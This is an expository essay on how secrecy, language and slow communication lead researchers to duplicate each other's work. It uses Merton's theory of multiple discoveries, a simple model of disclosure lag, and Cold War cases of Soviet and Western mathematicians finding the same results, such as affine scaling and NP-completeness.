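# Secrecy and communication barriers as causes of duplicated research

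## How a communication barrier leads to duplicated research

Research is duplicated when people unknowingly repeat work that others have already done. This happens when a communication barrier, such as a secrecy law or a foreign language, keeps a result from people who could use it. Soviet and Western mathematicians independently proved some of the same theorems during the Cold War. Weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies, manufacturers and drug companies have withheld results that outsiders then worked towards on their own, and the companies that train the most capable AI models now withhold some of their methods too. Two questions apply to all these cases: how much work people really did twice, and whether somebody else would have reached the withheld result anyway.

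The English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810, although nobody had ordered him to keep them secret. Other people later repeated his work and made the same discoveries. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how the sociologist Robert K. Merton used the case in 1961 to argue that individual genius cannot explain why discoveries happen.

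### Kinds of barrier

Some barriers are deliberate. Governments classify results so that only people with clearance may use them. Companies keep processes as trade secrets so that competitors have to work them out or buy them. Censors stop articles and letters. Researchers also hold findings back for a while to stay ahead of each other, which Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called a normal response to a profession that rewards originality heavily.

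Other barriers are unintentional. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) discusses the example of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Seki Takakazu's work on them was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published in Switzerland in 1713. Distance and language were enough to keep each mathematician from learning of the other's work. The delay between finishing a paper and printing it also keeps researchers unaware of each other's work, on a smaller scale.

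People who could use a result may overlook it even after it is published. *Re-inventing Willis* traces repeated discoveries of the branching process, the standard mathematics of a population whose members each leave a random number of offspring. Bienaymé and Cournot worked it out in 1845–47, Galton and Watson in 1873–75, Fisher in 1922, and Hawkins and Ulam in 1944, with several others in between. The paper's table covers a handful of such results and counts a rediscovery only if the later person reached the same result in the same way, yet almost every result in it has at least two rediscoveries. Merton described such cases as signals lost in the noise of a very large information system, which somebody then has to send again. Bienaymé and Cournot had not hidden their work, so openness alone does not end duplicated research, and the fair comparison for a secret result is a published one that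 people may still overlook.

### Repeated results, repeated failures and replication

A barrier can make people repeat a success or a failure, and the traces are very different. A rediscovery usually ends in a paper, a patent or a product, which somebody can later lay beside the original. A dead end leaves nothing to compare. If the first group does not report that an approach failed, the next group tries it, fails, and quite possibly reports nothing either. (In medicine this can mean a second set of patients taking a drug that an earlier trial had already found useless.)

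Merton quotes an 1828 complaint by followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon that, without an official inventory of discoveries, isolated men of science risked repeating each other's experiments every day, "efforts often as laborious as they are useless". They added that fear of a competitor drove the man of science to hide himself and work in haste. On their account, the race for priority leads to secrecy, which causes more duplication.

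Deliberate replication is a separate and useful activity, in which a group knowingly repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds. Accidental rediscovery can provide some of the same checking. Merton noted that independent discoveries confirm each other, although people have occasionally arrived independently at the same error. Rediscovery even has one advantage as a check, since the second group did not know what answer to expect. But it is an inefficient way to check a result, because the second group has to do the whole search itself.

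### A model of the disclosure lag

Suppose one group has a result and withholds it for a disclosure lag of *D* years. Meanwhile *n* other groups work on the same problem. Each has a discovery rate *h*, meaning that a group still searching has a chance *h* × *dt* of finding the result in any short stretch of time *dt*. The chance that a group is still searching after *t* years is then e^(−ht), and the chance that it finds the result before disclosure is 1 − e^(−hD). Across all the groups:

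expected rediscoveries = n(1 − e^(−hD))

Each group works until it finds the result or until disclosure makes further search pointless. Its expected working time is the integral of e^(−ht) from 0 to *D*, which comes to (1 − e^(−hD))/h. So:

expected repeated effort = n(1 − e^(−hD))/h group-years

Take four groups and a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, so that a group left alone needs five years on average.

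| Disclosure lag | Expected rediscoveries | Chance of at least one | Repeated effort (group-years) | Part of that effort by groups still searching at disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.2 | 18% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 55% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 98% | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 3.5 | over 99% | 17.3 | 5.4 |

A three-month lag, about what an ordinary journal might impose, causes roughly one group-year of repeated effort and usually no rediscovery. A five-year lag causes 12.6 group-years of repeated effort and two or three rediscoveries. Even then, more than half of the repeated effort comes from groups that are still searching when they hear of the discovery, and those groups leave no rediscovery for a historian to find.

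Harder problems make this worse. If the discovery rate falls to 0.01 a year and the lag stays at five years, expected rediscoveries fall to 0.2, while repeated effort rises to 19.5 group-years out of a possible 20. A barrier around a hard problem can therefore waste nearly all the work outsiders do on it, with almost no rediscoveries to reveal the waste. The same formulas apply to a dead end if *h* is the rate at which a group finds out that the approach fails, except that the failure may never be disclosed, in which case the lag doesn't end.

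The model assumes a constant discovery rate, no leakage of information past the barrier, and groups that all keep working on the same problem, none of which is quite true. Groups learn as they go, so their discovery rate probably rises with time. This would make short lags less wasteful than the table shows and add rediscoveries at long lags. Groups also run out of money, or turn to other questions because they lack the withheld result, which reduces duplication. The model also counts all of a searching group's time as lost, although the group may find something else on the way.

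Merton had a more basic objection to calling duplicated research wasteful. He pointed out that observers of a multiple discovery (the same result reached independently by more than one person or group) know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists a given problem needs, or how able they must be. If a funder cuts the field to a single grant to avoid duplication, the discovery may not be made at all in the period that matters.

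The model supports him, subject to his own distinction between routine and basic problems. Redundant groups add little on easy problems but are close to necessary on hard ones. The chance that at least one of *n* groups solves a problem within *T* years is 1 − e^(−nhT). At a discovery rate *h* of 0.2 a year, one group has a 63% chance within five years, and a fifth group raises the chance only from 98% to 99%. At 0.02 a year, one group has a chance of about 10%, and a fifth still adds 6 percentage points.

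This is a reason for parallel work before anyone has the answer, but a much weaker one after a group has found the answer and not published it. From then on, work by outsiders raises only the chance that somebody will publish the solution, because the problem has already been solved.

### What a barrier shows about replaceable results

Under open publication, it is hard to find out whether others would have reached a result anyway, with its discoverer mainly making it come sooner, because the first paper stops everyone else. Merton claimed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple discoveries, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. In his view, the first announcement of those discoveries forestalled the others. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counted among Merton's more plausible supporting observations that scientists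 worry about priority, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close.

Forestalling can explain away any discovery made by only one group, since it is always possible to say that a second group would have made it too had it not heard of the first group's result. A communication barrier makes it possible to test this explanation, because the second group does not hear of the result and can finish its work.

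Suppose a result stayed behind a barrier for five years and two outside groups reached it in that time. If four groups were trying, the fitted discovery rate per group is −ln(1 − 2/4)/5, or about 0.14 a year. Without the original discoverer, the average wait for the result would have been 1/(nh) years, where n is the number of groups and h is the discovery rate, which gives 1.8 years. If twenty groups were trying, the fitted rate drops to about 0.02 a year and the wait rises only to 2.4 years, but the repeated effort rises from 14 group-years to 95.

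The number of groups that tried, which Merton said is usually unknown, matters a great deal for estimating the wasted work but rather little for estimating replaceability. Cases with a barrier should therefore be better evidence of how soon a result would have come anyway than of how much labour the barrier wasted. Two rediscoveries are a tiny sample, however, and any flaw in the count carries over into the estimate.

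### Missing cases, leakage and existence signals

Historians can count only the rediscoveries that came to light, which biases estimates of how often secret results are rediscovered in both directions. Some groups reach a secret result but don't disclose it, because their own work is also secret or because they drop the paper after learning that someone else was first. Their silence makes rediscovery look too rare. But historians also choose cases because a rediscovery occurred. They seldom write about a secret result that nobody else came close to finding for twenty years, so withheld results seem more likely to be rediscovered than they are.

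Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists the familiar cases of Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and Bell and Gray with the telephone. Such lists don't show how common duplication is, because they don't count the discoveries made only once. Larger datasets help with published science, but much less with secret research. INSEAD Knowledge describes Michaël Bikard's collection of 10,927 pairs of papers, which lets users set their own threshold for calling two papers twins. The criteria are how often later papers cite the two together, how similar their content is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. A result that stayed classified for a decade scores poorly on most of these measures, because during that time nobody could cite it and no journal could print it beside a matching paper.

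People who claim that they had a result first but did not publish it have an obvious interest in being believed, and a communication barrier makes their claims harder to check. Merton tells of the American surgeon William Halsted, whose biographer called him indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, the same book prints a letter in which Halsted says that he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. Halsted may well have been right, but dated documents are much better evidence than recollections.

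Leakage is information that gets past the barrier through spies, rumour, staff who change employers, or copied products. It means that later work is not fully independent. A complete leak is copying, and a historian who mistakes it for rediscovery will overestimate how replaceable the result was. Most leaks are partial and harder to classify. A group that hears that one of three approaches is worthless can skip part of the search, but it still has real work to do. In the model, the outsiders' discovery rate rises when the leak occurs, so the rate inferred from their success is too high for a group with no help.

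An existence signal is weaker, because it shows that something can be done but not how. A company that sells a new material but keeps the recipe secret sends this signal to every competitor. The competitors learn no technical details, but they now know that the search can succeed, so they search harder and others join them. If an existence signal doubles the discovery rate in the worked example to 0.4 a year and doubles the number of groups to eight, expected rediscoveries over five years rise from 2.5 to 6.9.

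The existence signal is perhaps the most awkward of these problems for judging replaceability, since the rediscoverers can honestly say they worked everything out for themselves. Their success shows that competent people could reach the result once they knew it existed, but it does not show whether they would have started without that knowledge.

### Ripe ideas or slow news

Before Merton, the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had written about independent discovery in 1917, and the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 independent discoveries and inventions in 1922. Merton liked to point out that the idea had itself been rediscovered repeatedly for centuries without anyone developing it much. In his version, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He still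 allowed for genius, arguing that a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser ones. The model can represent this because discovery rates add, so one group with a rate of 0.8 a year is equivalent to four groups with a rate of 0.2 each.

A 1983 paper by the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner sets out to test the communication theory, which holds that multiple discoveries depend on how fast news of a discovery spreads. When news travels slowly, several people can reach a result before they hear of the first success, whereas fast news lets them stop once the first discovery is announced. If the theory is right, multiple discoveries should become rarer as journals and mail get faster, and the time between the first and last discoverer should shrink.

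The two accounts are compatible, but they explain multiple discoveries differently. Merton took a long list of them as a sign that ideas emerge when a field is ready for them, while the communication theory attributes the list at least partly to news of results spreading slowly. The formula for expected rediscoveries includes both explanations, since the count rises with the number of groups, their discovery rate and the communication lag. A count alone therefore cannot separate the three factors. Separating them requires cases where the length of the lag is known, and some of the best involve secrecy, because classification and declassification have recorded dates.

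There is also a statistical argument about the same lists. If people make each potential discovery independently and at random, with the same average number of discoverers for each, the number of discoverers per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare independent events. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37% one, 18% two, and about 8% three or more. Very large groups of co-discoverers should be extremely rare.

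Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute this pattern with citation data. They use the disruption index, which compares the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references with the number that cite both. A high score means that the paper has displaced its predecessors. They find that such a paper mainly displaces its most-cited reference, which is usually on the same subject. Among the top 2% of papers by this index, a paper and its most-cited reference share a field with probability 0.62, compared with 0.015 by chance. They therefore treat papers that displace the same reference as instances of the same multiple discovery. They grouped 12,564 articles this way, all published between 1900 and 2020 and with at least 100 citations and a high index.

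Group sizes had a long tail, with many more large groups than a Poisson distribution predicts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 collected by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, where multiples were identified by the similarity between proteins. They conclude that Merton's mathematics fails but that his main claim, that discoveries come out of their historical context, still holds.

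The agreement across four datasets is good evidence against the simple Poisson model, but weaker evidence that discoveries are inevitable. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may contain different results, and the second team may have known all about the first team's work. In one of the study's own examples, Li and colleagues present Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as proposing the double helix independently of Watson and Crick, yet Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model. Citation counts cannot detect such leakage.

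A long tail of discoveries with many discoverers is consistent with both Merton's broader view and the communication theory. Suppose half of all problems attract 0.2 discoverers on average and the other half 1.8. The overall average is still one, but discoveries with five or more discoverers occur about five times as often as in a single Poisson distribution with that average. Problems surely differ in difficulty, how many people work on them and how long the news takes to travel, so a discovery rate estimated from one secret may be badly wrong for the next.

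## Results found twice in Soviet and Western mathematics

Soviet and Western mathematicians published most of their Cold War results in open journals, so anyone can now compare the dates. Censorship, travel controls, a language that few Western mathematicians could read, and lack of interest all kept the two groups apart, but some of these barriers did much more damage than others. In the best-documented case, at least five Western groups reinvented a method that had been in print in English for about eighteen years.

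### Controls on Soviet mathematicians

Russian mathematicians used to publish abroad routinely. During the First World War, Nikolai Luzin, who led the Moscow school of analysis, and three of his students sent important papers to the *Comptes Rendus* in Paris, and the journal printed them quickly. Pavel Aleksandrov and Pavel Uryson, the first Soviet mathematicians allowed to go abroad, travelled to Göttingen in the summers of 1923 and 1924. Lorentz, who studied and taught at Leningrad University from 1928 to 1942, tells this history partly from memory in *Mathematics and Politics in the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1953* (2002).

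Over two weeks in July 1936, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, printed eight long articles attacking Luzin. They accused him of recommending undeserving people for posts, taking results from his students, hiding anti-Soviet beliefs, and publishing poor papers at home while sending his best ones abroad. The Academy of Sciences tried him before a commission that included several of his former students. On the morning of its second session, *Pravda* also criticised Aleksandrov, Andrei Kolmogorov, Sergei Bernstein and Aleksandr Khinchin for publishing abroad. Those of the four who sat on the commission had to accept the criticism and promise to behave better. Luzin told the commission sarcastically that Soviet newspapers had called his theoretical work harmful, so he had sent it abroad to avoid polluting Soviet mathematics. Stalin's office then softened the verdict, and Luzin stayed in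 the Academy.

The historian Christopher Hollings argues in *Personal Communications* that foreign publication was only a pretext in the Luzin affair, because *Pravda* called Luzin's foreign papers sabotage but treated those of other mathematicians as lapses of judgement. Lorentz's account of Aleksandrov's hatred for Luzin, his former teacher, supports this view. Even as a pretext, the charge could still frighten mathematicians in Moscow, who had all now seen a colleague accused of publishing abroad.

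The Luzin affair was probably only one cause of the turn to Russian-language journals, which had already begun before the trial. In 1931 the Moscow journal *Matematicheskii Sbornik* published an appeal titled "Soviet mathematicians, support your journal!" In *Linguistic Access to Publications*, Hollings dates the push to publish only in Russian mainly to Stalin's era, with early signs in the Russian periodicals that appeared during the First World War. According to *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* in Physics Today, the Communist Party eventually required Soviet scientists to publish in Russian.

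Personal contact between Soviet and Western mathematicians was fairly easy in the 1920s, harder under Stalin, slightly better during the Second World War and much better after Stalin's death in 1953. Even then, Soviet mathematicians needed official permission for each foreign trip, and journals would not print a paper without a certificate that it contained nothing secret. In essays published in the West in 1971, the biologist Zhores Medvedev described the application procedure for travel and the postal censors who opened foreign letters. Western governments also put up obstacles. The United States refused the physicist Paul Dirac a visa, probably because he had visited the Soviet Union several times before the war.

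In *Parallel Worlds*, Gerovitch (2013) lists secrecy rules, limited access to foreign literature and discrimination in university admissions among the postwar constraints on Soviet mathematics. He argues that the field thrived anyway because mathematicians built their own network of study circles, special schools and open research seminars. Seminars spread ideas quickly among people who could attend, so a result could be familiar in Moscow well before a foreigner had any chance to read about it.

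### Journals crossed more easily than people

Hollings (2016), in *Scientific Communication Across the Iron Curtain*, concludes that Soviet and Western scientists could generally get each other's publications. Western scientists had more trouble with language, while Soviet scientists had more trouble with bureaucracy. Gerovitch's complaint about foreign literature suggests that access varied with the institution and the decade. But Soviet publishers translated Western mathematics even in the 1930s. Lorentz remembers a Russian edition of Antoni Zygmund's *Trigonometric Series* that cost about a third as much as a kilo of butter.

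Soviet papers reached Western scientists who could not read Russian. A 1948 study found that a third of all scientific papers in languages other than English were in Russian. In his review of Hollings's book for the Mathematical Association of America, Charles Ashbacher (2016) draws from it another cause, the belief among Western scientists that Soviet science was backward and not worth following.

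The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shook that belief, and Western societies and publishers began translating Soviet journals from cover to cover. Ruggles noted in *Translations of Soviet Publications* that people loudly demanded translations but made rather little use of the ones that already existed. Some commentators thought the volume of scientific literature was a worse problem than the language barrier.

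The brevity of Soviet reports added to the communication barrier. *Doklady*, the Academy of Sciences' journal for short reports, limited notes to four pages and printed them within a few months. Authors usually stated their results there and promised the proofs for later. This was a good way to establish priority, and Lorentz says that it mattered in disputes. Readers abroad, however, often saw only a claim in Russian, with the proof still to appear in another journal.

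### Affine scaling

Linear programming is the problem of minimizing a weighted sum of quantities, such as their total cost, subject to linear constraints and with no quantity negative. An oil refiner choosing the cheapest blend of crude oils faces a problem of this kind. The permitted combinations form a solid with flat faces, and if a cheapest combination exists, at least one corner is a cheapest combination. The simplex method, the standard technique since the late 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, while an interior-point method moves through the inside of the solid.

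Affine scaling is one of the simplest interior-point methods. From a point close to a face, a step straight downhill may hit the face almost immediately. The method addresses this by measuring each quantity as a multiple of its current value, which turns the current point into (1, 1, ..., 1) and puts it at the same distance from every zero limit. It then finds the steepest downhill direction that respects the constraints, moves some way along it, and converts back to the original units.

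A mixture of two ingredients, which cost 1 and 2 per unit, must total one unit. The problem is to minimise x₁ + 2x₂ with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither quantity negative. At the starting point (0.5, 0.5), the cost is 1.5. In the new units, each ingredient comes in lots of 0.5, so the costs per lot are 0.5 and 1. Because any change must keep the total fixed, the next step is to subtract the average cost per lot, 0.75, from both costs. This gives (−0.25, 0.25), the direction in which the total cost rises. The cost falls in the opposite direction, proportional to (1, −1), which means using more of the cheaper ingredient and less of the expensive one.

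In the original units the boundary in that direction is at (1, 0). Going 90% of the way gives (0.95, 0.05), and the cost falls from 1.5 to 1.05. A second step of the same kind reaches (0.995, 0.005) at a cost of 1.005, against a best possible cost of 1. (With two ingredients there is only one line to move along, so rescaling cannot change the direction. With three or more it can, and this is where the method earns its keep.)

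I. I. Dikin published the affine scaling method in a two-page note in *Doklady* in 1967, when he was a graduate student of Leonid Kantorovich, the founder of Soviet linear programming. An English version appeared the same year in *Soviet Mathematics Doklady*, the American cover-to-cover translation of the journal's mathematics. In 1974 Dikin published a proof that the method converges to a solution in the Soviet series *Upravlyaemye Sistemy*. He later applied the method to energy planning.

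Western researchers rediscovered the affine scaling method while looking for a simpler version of an algorithm that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984. His interior-point algorithm used projective transformations, a more complicated kind of rescaling. It was guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and he claimed that it beat the simplex method in practice. Monteiro, Tsuchiya and Wang (1993), in *A simplified global convergence proof of the affine scaling algorithm*, date the rediscovery to 1985 and credit it to Earl Barnes, to Karmarkar and Ramakrishnan, and to Robert Vanderbei with Marc Meketon and Barry Freedman.

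Dikin read Barnes's article in the journal *Mathematical Programming* and responded in *Letter to the Editor* (1988). He claimed that Barnes's algorithm was the one in his own 1967 paper, that two of Barnes's theorems followed from his own 1974 theorem, and that Karmarkar's method was a modification of his.

In a note below the letter, the editor accepted that Dikin had proposed affine scaling more than twenty years earlier and described his convergence results as essentially equivalent to Barnes's, though obtained by different methods. The editor objected to the claim about Karmarkar because Karmarkar's algorithm had a polynomial time bound, which Dikin's was not known to have, and used projective transformations and potential functions, which Dikin had not used. The editor also named two more rediscoveries, by Cavalier and Soyster in 1985 and by Kortanek and Shi in 1987. Monteiro and colleagues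 list three others, for a total of five.

The five versions differed from Dikin's. In the rescaled units, a ball of radius 1 fits around the current point without crossing any of the zero limits, and in the original units it becomes an ellipsoid. Dikin stepped to the ellipsoid's surface, Barnes stepped part of the way there, and Vanderbei's group ignored the ellipsoid and stepped a fixed fraction of the way to the nearest face. With a fraction of 90%, the three rules give these first steps in the two-ingredient example.

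| Version | Length of the step | Next point | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dikin | To the surface of the ellipsoid | (0.854, 0.146) | 1.146 |
| Barnes | 90% of the way to that surface | (0.818, 0.182) | 1.182 |
| Vanderbei, Meketon and Freedman | 90% of the way to the nearest face | (0.95, 0.05) | 1.05 |

The long step of Vanderbei's group was a practical improvement, and by 1990 every implementation used it, but Dikin was ahead on theory. Vanderbei and Lagarias (1990), in *I. I. Dikin's Convergence Result for the Affine-Scaling Algorithm*, point out that he assumed only primal nondegeneracy, which roughly means that no more constraints than necessary meet at any corner. The Western proofs they knew of also assumed dual nondegeneracy, which rules out edges along which the cost stays constant. Practical problems nearly always break both assumptions, so doing without one of them had some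 value. The editor's phrase "essentially equivalent" therefore seems a little ungenerous.

Vanderbei and Lagarias also found and repaired two small gaps in the 1974 proof. Dikin used a fact about the limiting costs before showing that the quantities behind it converge, and his proof that a certain matrix stays bounded used an argument they could not make work. Their account of Dikin's priority is more convincing than a claim by Dikin alone, because Vanderbei was one of the rediscoverers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

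Dikin had published a very short note on a new way to solve problems that the simplex method already solved well, and few people had a reason to care until Karmarkar gave them one. Secrecy does not explain the oversight. Neither does language, at least for the method itself, because anyone with access to the translated journal could have read it in English, though the 1974 proof was much harder to find. Western inattention to Soviet work may have contributed, but a similar two-page note from the United States might well have been overlooked too.

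The five rediscoveries are also weaker evidence of replaceability than they look, because all the groups started from Karmarkar's work, though nothing suggests that any of them knew of Dikin's. These accounts record no Western rediscovery between 1967 and 1984, then five in about three years. A constant discovery rate, as in the disclosure-lag model, fits this pattern badly. Affine scaling became highly replaceable once Karmarkar had published, since several people then simplified his algorithm in the same way almost at once.

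Rederiving the method was probably little work for the Western groups compared with the programming and testing that followed, most of which they would have had to do anyway. Their ignorance of Dikin's work seems to have wasted more effort in the theory, where they produced convergence proofs weaker than one already in print. Progress after contact supports this. By 1993 Dikin had proved convergence for long steps, up to half the way to the boundary, without either nondegeneracy assumption, and Tsuchiya and Muramatsu had separately done the same for steps of up to two-thirds of the way. Dikin's proof relied on an earlier paper by Tsuchiya for some important parts of the argument, and both proofs used an idea from another paper by Dikin.

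### Khachiyan's algorithm reached the West in three months

Another Soviet result in linear programming reached the West far more quickly. Nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve every linear programme in polynomial time until Leonid Khachiyan showed that one could. He published the result in *Doklady* in February 1979, in four pages without proofs. *Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026), from the American operations-research society INFORMS, recounts what happened next.

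In May 1979 the Austrian mathematician Rainer Burkard brought a blurry photocopy, mailed to him by a friend at the Polish Academy of Sciences, to a conference at Oberwolfach in West Germany. Eugene Lawler of Berkeley made a loose English translation with help from a Czech colleague who knew Russian, and sent it to about a dozen people in the United States, hoping one of them would check the claims. Péter Gács and László Lovász, two Hungarians visiting Stanford, checked them in July and supplied the missing proofs in a couple of days, a task Lovász reportedly rated "medium-hard". About 300 people heard the result at a conference in Montréal at the end of August.

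Khachiyan had already written the proofs, which a Soviet journal received in December 1978, before the short note appeared, and printed in early 1980. Gács and Lovász therefore duplicated his work, but only a few days of it. They also worked from his theorem and algorithm, so their success doesn't show whether they would have found either one unaided.

George Dantzig, who had invented the simplex method, said that he and many others had spent a lot of time looking for a polynomial-time algorithm. "I feel stupid that I didn't see it," he told *Science*. Their failure is mild evidence that Khachiyan's result was harder to replace than Dikin's. Karmarkar's polynomial-time algorithm followed five years later, but by then everyone knew that one was possible.

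Both results appeared in the same Soviet journal, in papers a few pages long on the same problem. Khachiyan's result drew attention in the West faster, most likely because it answered a question that Western specialists were already asking. They recognised its importance even from a bad photocopy of a paper they could not read.

### Linear programming itself

An earlier result by Dikin's teacher, Kantorovich, was also found twice. In 1938, when Kantorovich was a young professor in Leningrad, a plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of log among its machines to get the most output. He saw that many planning problems had the same mathematical form, and Leningrad University published his booklet on them in 1939. His solution gave each constraint a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, that measures how much the plan would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly.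 Western economists now call these numbers shadow prices.

Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch economist in Washington, worked on routing Allied merchant ships during the war and derived prices for shipping of the same kind as those in Kantorovich's 1939 booklet. In 1947 Dantzig, who was planning programmes for the US Air Force, formulated the general linear programming problem and invented the simplex method. Neither knew of the booklet. Koopmans came across a short paper by Kantorovich in the 1950s, wrote to him in 1956, and helped publish an English translation of the booklet in 1960.

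Kantorovich's work on linear programming took about 21 years to reach the West, where researchers reached the general problem independently after only eight. They repeated his formulation and the idea of shadow prices, but the simplex method and the use of electronic computers to run it were new. Kantorovich had given ways of finding the multipliers that correspond to shadow prices, but no general procedure as convenient as the simplex method. Khachiyan and Dikin later worked in a field that both Soviet and Western researchers had shaped.

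Opposition within the Soviet Union may have been more damaging than the barrier with the West. Kantorovich's method derived prices from an optimisation, which conflicted with the Marxist doctrine that value comes from labour, and Soviet economists were hostile. He wrote a book applying the method to the whole economy in 1942 but could not publish it until 1959. In the meantime, the Soviet planners who could have gained most from his work made little use of it, although many of them were within walking distance of a library that held his booklet. He and Koopmans shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

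### NP-completeness

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. It is quick to check that a timetable has no clashes, but making one may require trying an enormous number of combinations. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

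In May 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes a logical formula true. Cook took an arbitrary checking program and wrote a formula that describes its run step by step. The formula can be made true exactly when some answer passes the check. In 1972 Richard Karp of Berkeley extended the list of problems with this property to 21, many of them of practical interest, and research on the subject grew quickly.

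Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's in Moscow, reached the same idea from Soviet research on *perebor*, or brute-force search. A Soviet journal received his paper in June 1972 and printed it in 1973. The two-page paper contains hardly any proofs and gives six problems that are universal in the same sense. Unlike Cook, Levin also stated that such problems have a search procedure as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. Western computer scientists mostly learned of the paper years later, and the result is now named after both men.

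Later accounts date Levin's discovery to 1971, which would make it nearly simultaneous with Cook's. Halsted's claim to have anticipated his rival is a reason to prefer the documents to such accounts, and the documents place Levin thirteen months behind Cook. Either way, the gap is too short to blame much on the Iron Curtain. Two groups in the same country can easily miss each other's work for a year, particularly when one of them publishes in conference proceedings. The barrier did more harm after 1973, when Western researchers lacked Levin's search procedure although it was already in print.

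### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses usually have no such short description, and the shortest program that prints them may be little shorter than the list itself.

An obvious objection is that the length depends on the programming language. The answer is a theorem. If U and V are two universal languages, meaning that each can express any program, then for every string x

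K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K is the complexity in each language and c is a constant that does not depend on x. The proof is short. Write a translator from V into U once, put it in front of the shortest V program for x, and the combination is a U program for x. The constant c is the length of the translator. For long strings the choice of language therefore makes little difference.

Ray Solomonoff, working in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first to measure the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He wanted a general theory of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. He circulated a report on it in 1960 and published two journal articles in 1964. Kolmogorov published his version in Moscow in 1965 as part of a study of what information is. Gregory Chaitin, a teenage undergraduate in New York, submitted his work in 1965 and published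 it in 1966 and 1969. He wanted to define a random sequence, and at first measured complexity by the size of the machine that produces the string instead of the length of a program.

Kolmogorov did not know about Solomonoff's work at first, and credited him in print after learning of it. Cold War barriers may not fully explain this duplication, because Chaitin did not know about the work either, although he lived a few hours' drive from Solomonoff, read the same language and faced no censor. Solomonoff's articles were in an American journal before Chaitin submitted anything, but they were about prediction, and a student thinking about randomness had no particular reason to look there.

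The Iron Curtain may have kept Kolmogorov from hearing of the earlier work sooner, but his rediscovery is not proof of this, because an American who faced no such barrier made the same discovery at nearly the same time. The other pairs have the same weakness to varying degrees, since nobody knows how often two Western groups would have overlooked each other in similar circumstances. Measuring the barrier's effect requires comparing whole fields, as the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran did after Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the 1990s.

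## What isolation did to mathematics and science as a whole

By the 1980s Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in rather different subjects, which limited how much of each other's work they could repeat. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares Soviet and American papers from 1984 to 1989 by field. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

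These ratios put a rough ceiling on duplication. Even if every Soviet statistics paper from those years had matched a different American paper, 94% of the American papers would still have had no Soviet counterpart. In integral equations every American paper could in principle have had one. The true amount was surely far lower, because two papers in the same field usually prove different theorems. (The ceiling also leaves out matches with older papers, such as Dikin's note on affine scaling.)

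The specialisation was far from complete. Quantum theory was the third most popular field in both countries, with 6.8% of Soviet papers and 5.9% of American ones. The top two Soviet fields were partial and ordinary differential equations, while the top two American fields were statistics and the combined category of operations research and mathematical programming, which includes linear programming. So the United States had plenty of people who could rediscover affine scaling when Karmarkar revived interest in interior-point methods.

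### Why the two sides specialised

Borjas and Doran attribute most of the difference to where influential mathematicians happened to work. Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted the teenage Vladimir Arnold in the 1950s. Arnold later founded symplectic topology, a geometry that grew out of mechanics. Soviet mathematicians were still unusually strong in mechanics and differential equations thirty years later. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed the topology of manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension, and their students continued the work. Nobody started a comparable school in the Soviet Union. An American panel found in 1961 that Soviet mathematicians had made no significant contributions to algebraic geometry, and the field was still weak there in the 1980s.

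Isolation probably helped to preserve these initial differences, though it did not cause them. A Moscow student who wanted to learn topology from Milnor could not simply move to Princeton. Other causes would have operated even without a barrier to the West. Soviet institutes had less money for computers, and Lawrence Shepp of Bell Labs told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant massaging sensitive data. Borjas and Doran give no comparable figures for two countries in open contact, so it is hard to say how much of the specialisation was due to isolation.

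### Knowledge that Americans lacked

In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked the Americans he thought might know the answer, but none could help. Then he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had studied such problems extensively. Diaconis said the contact had opened "a whole new world" to him.

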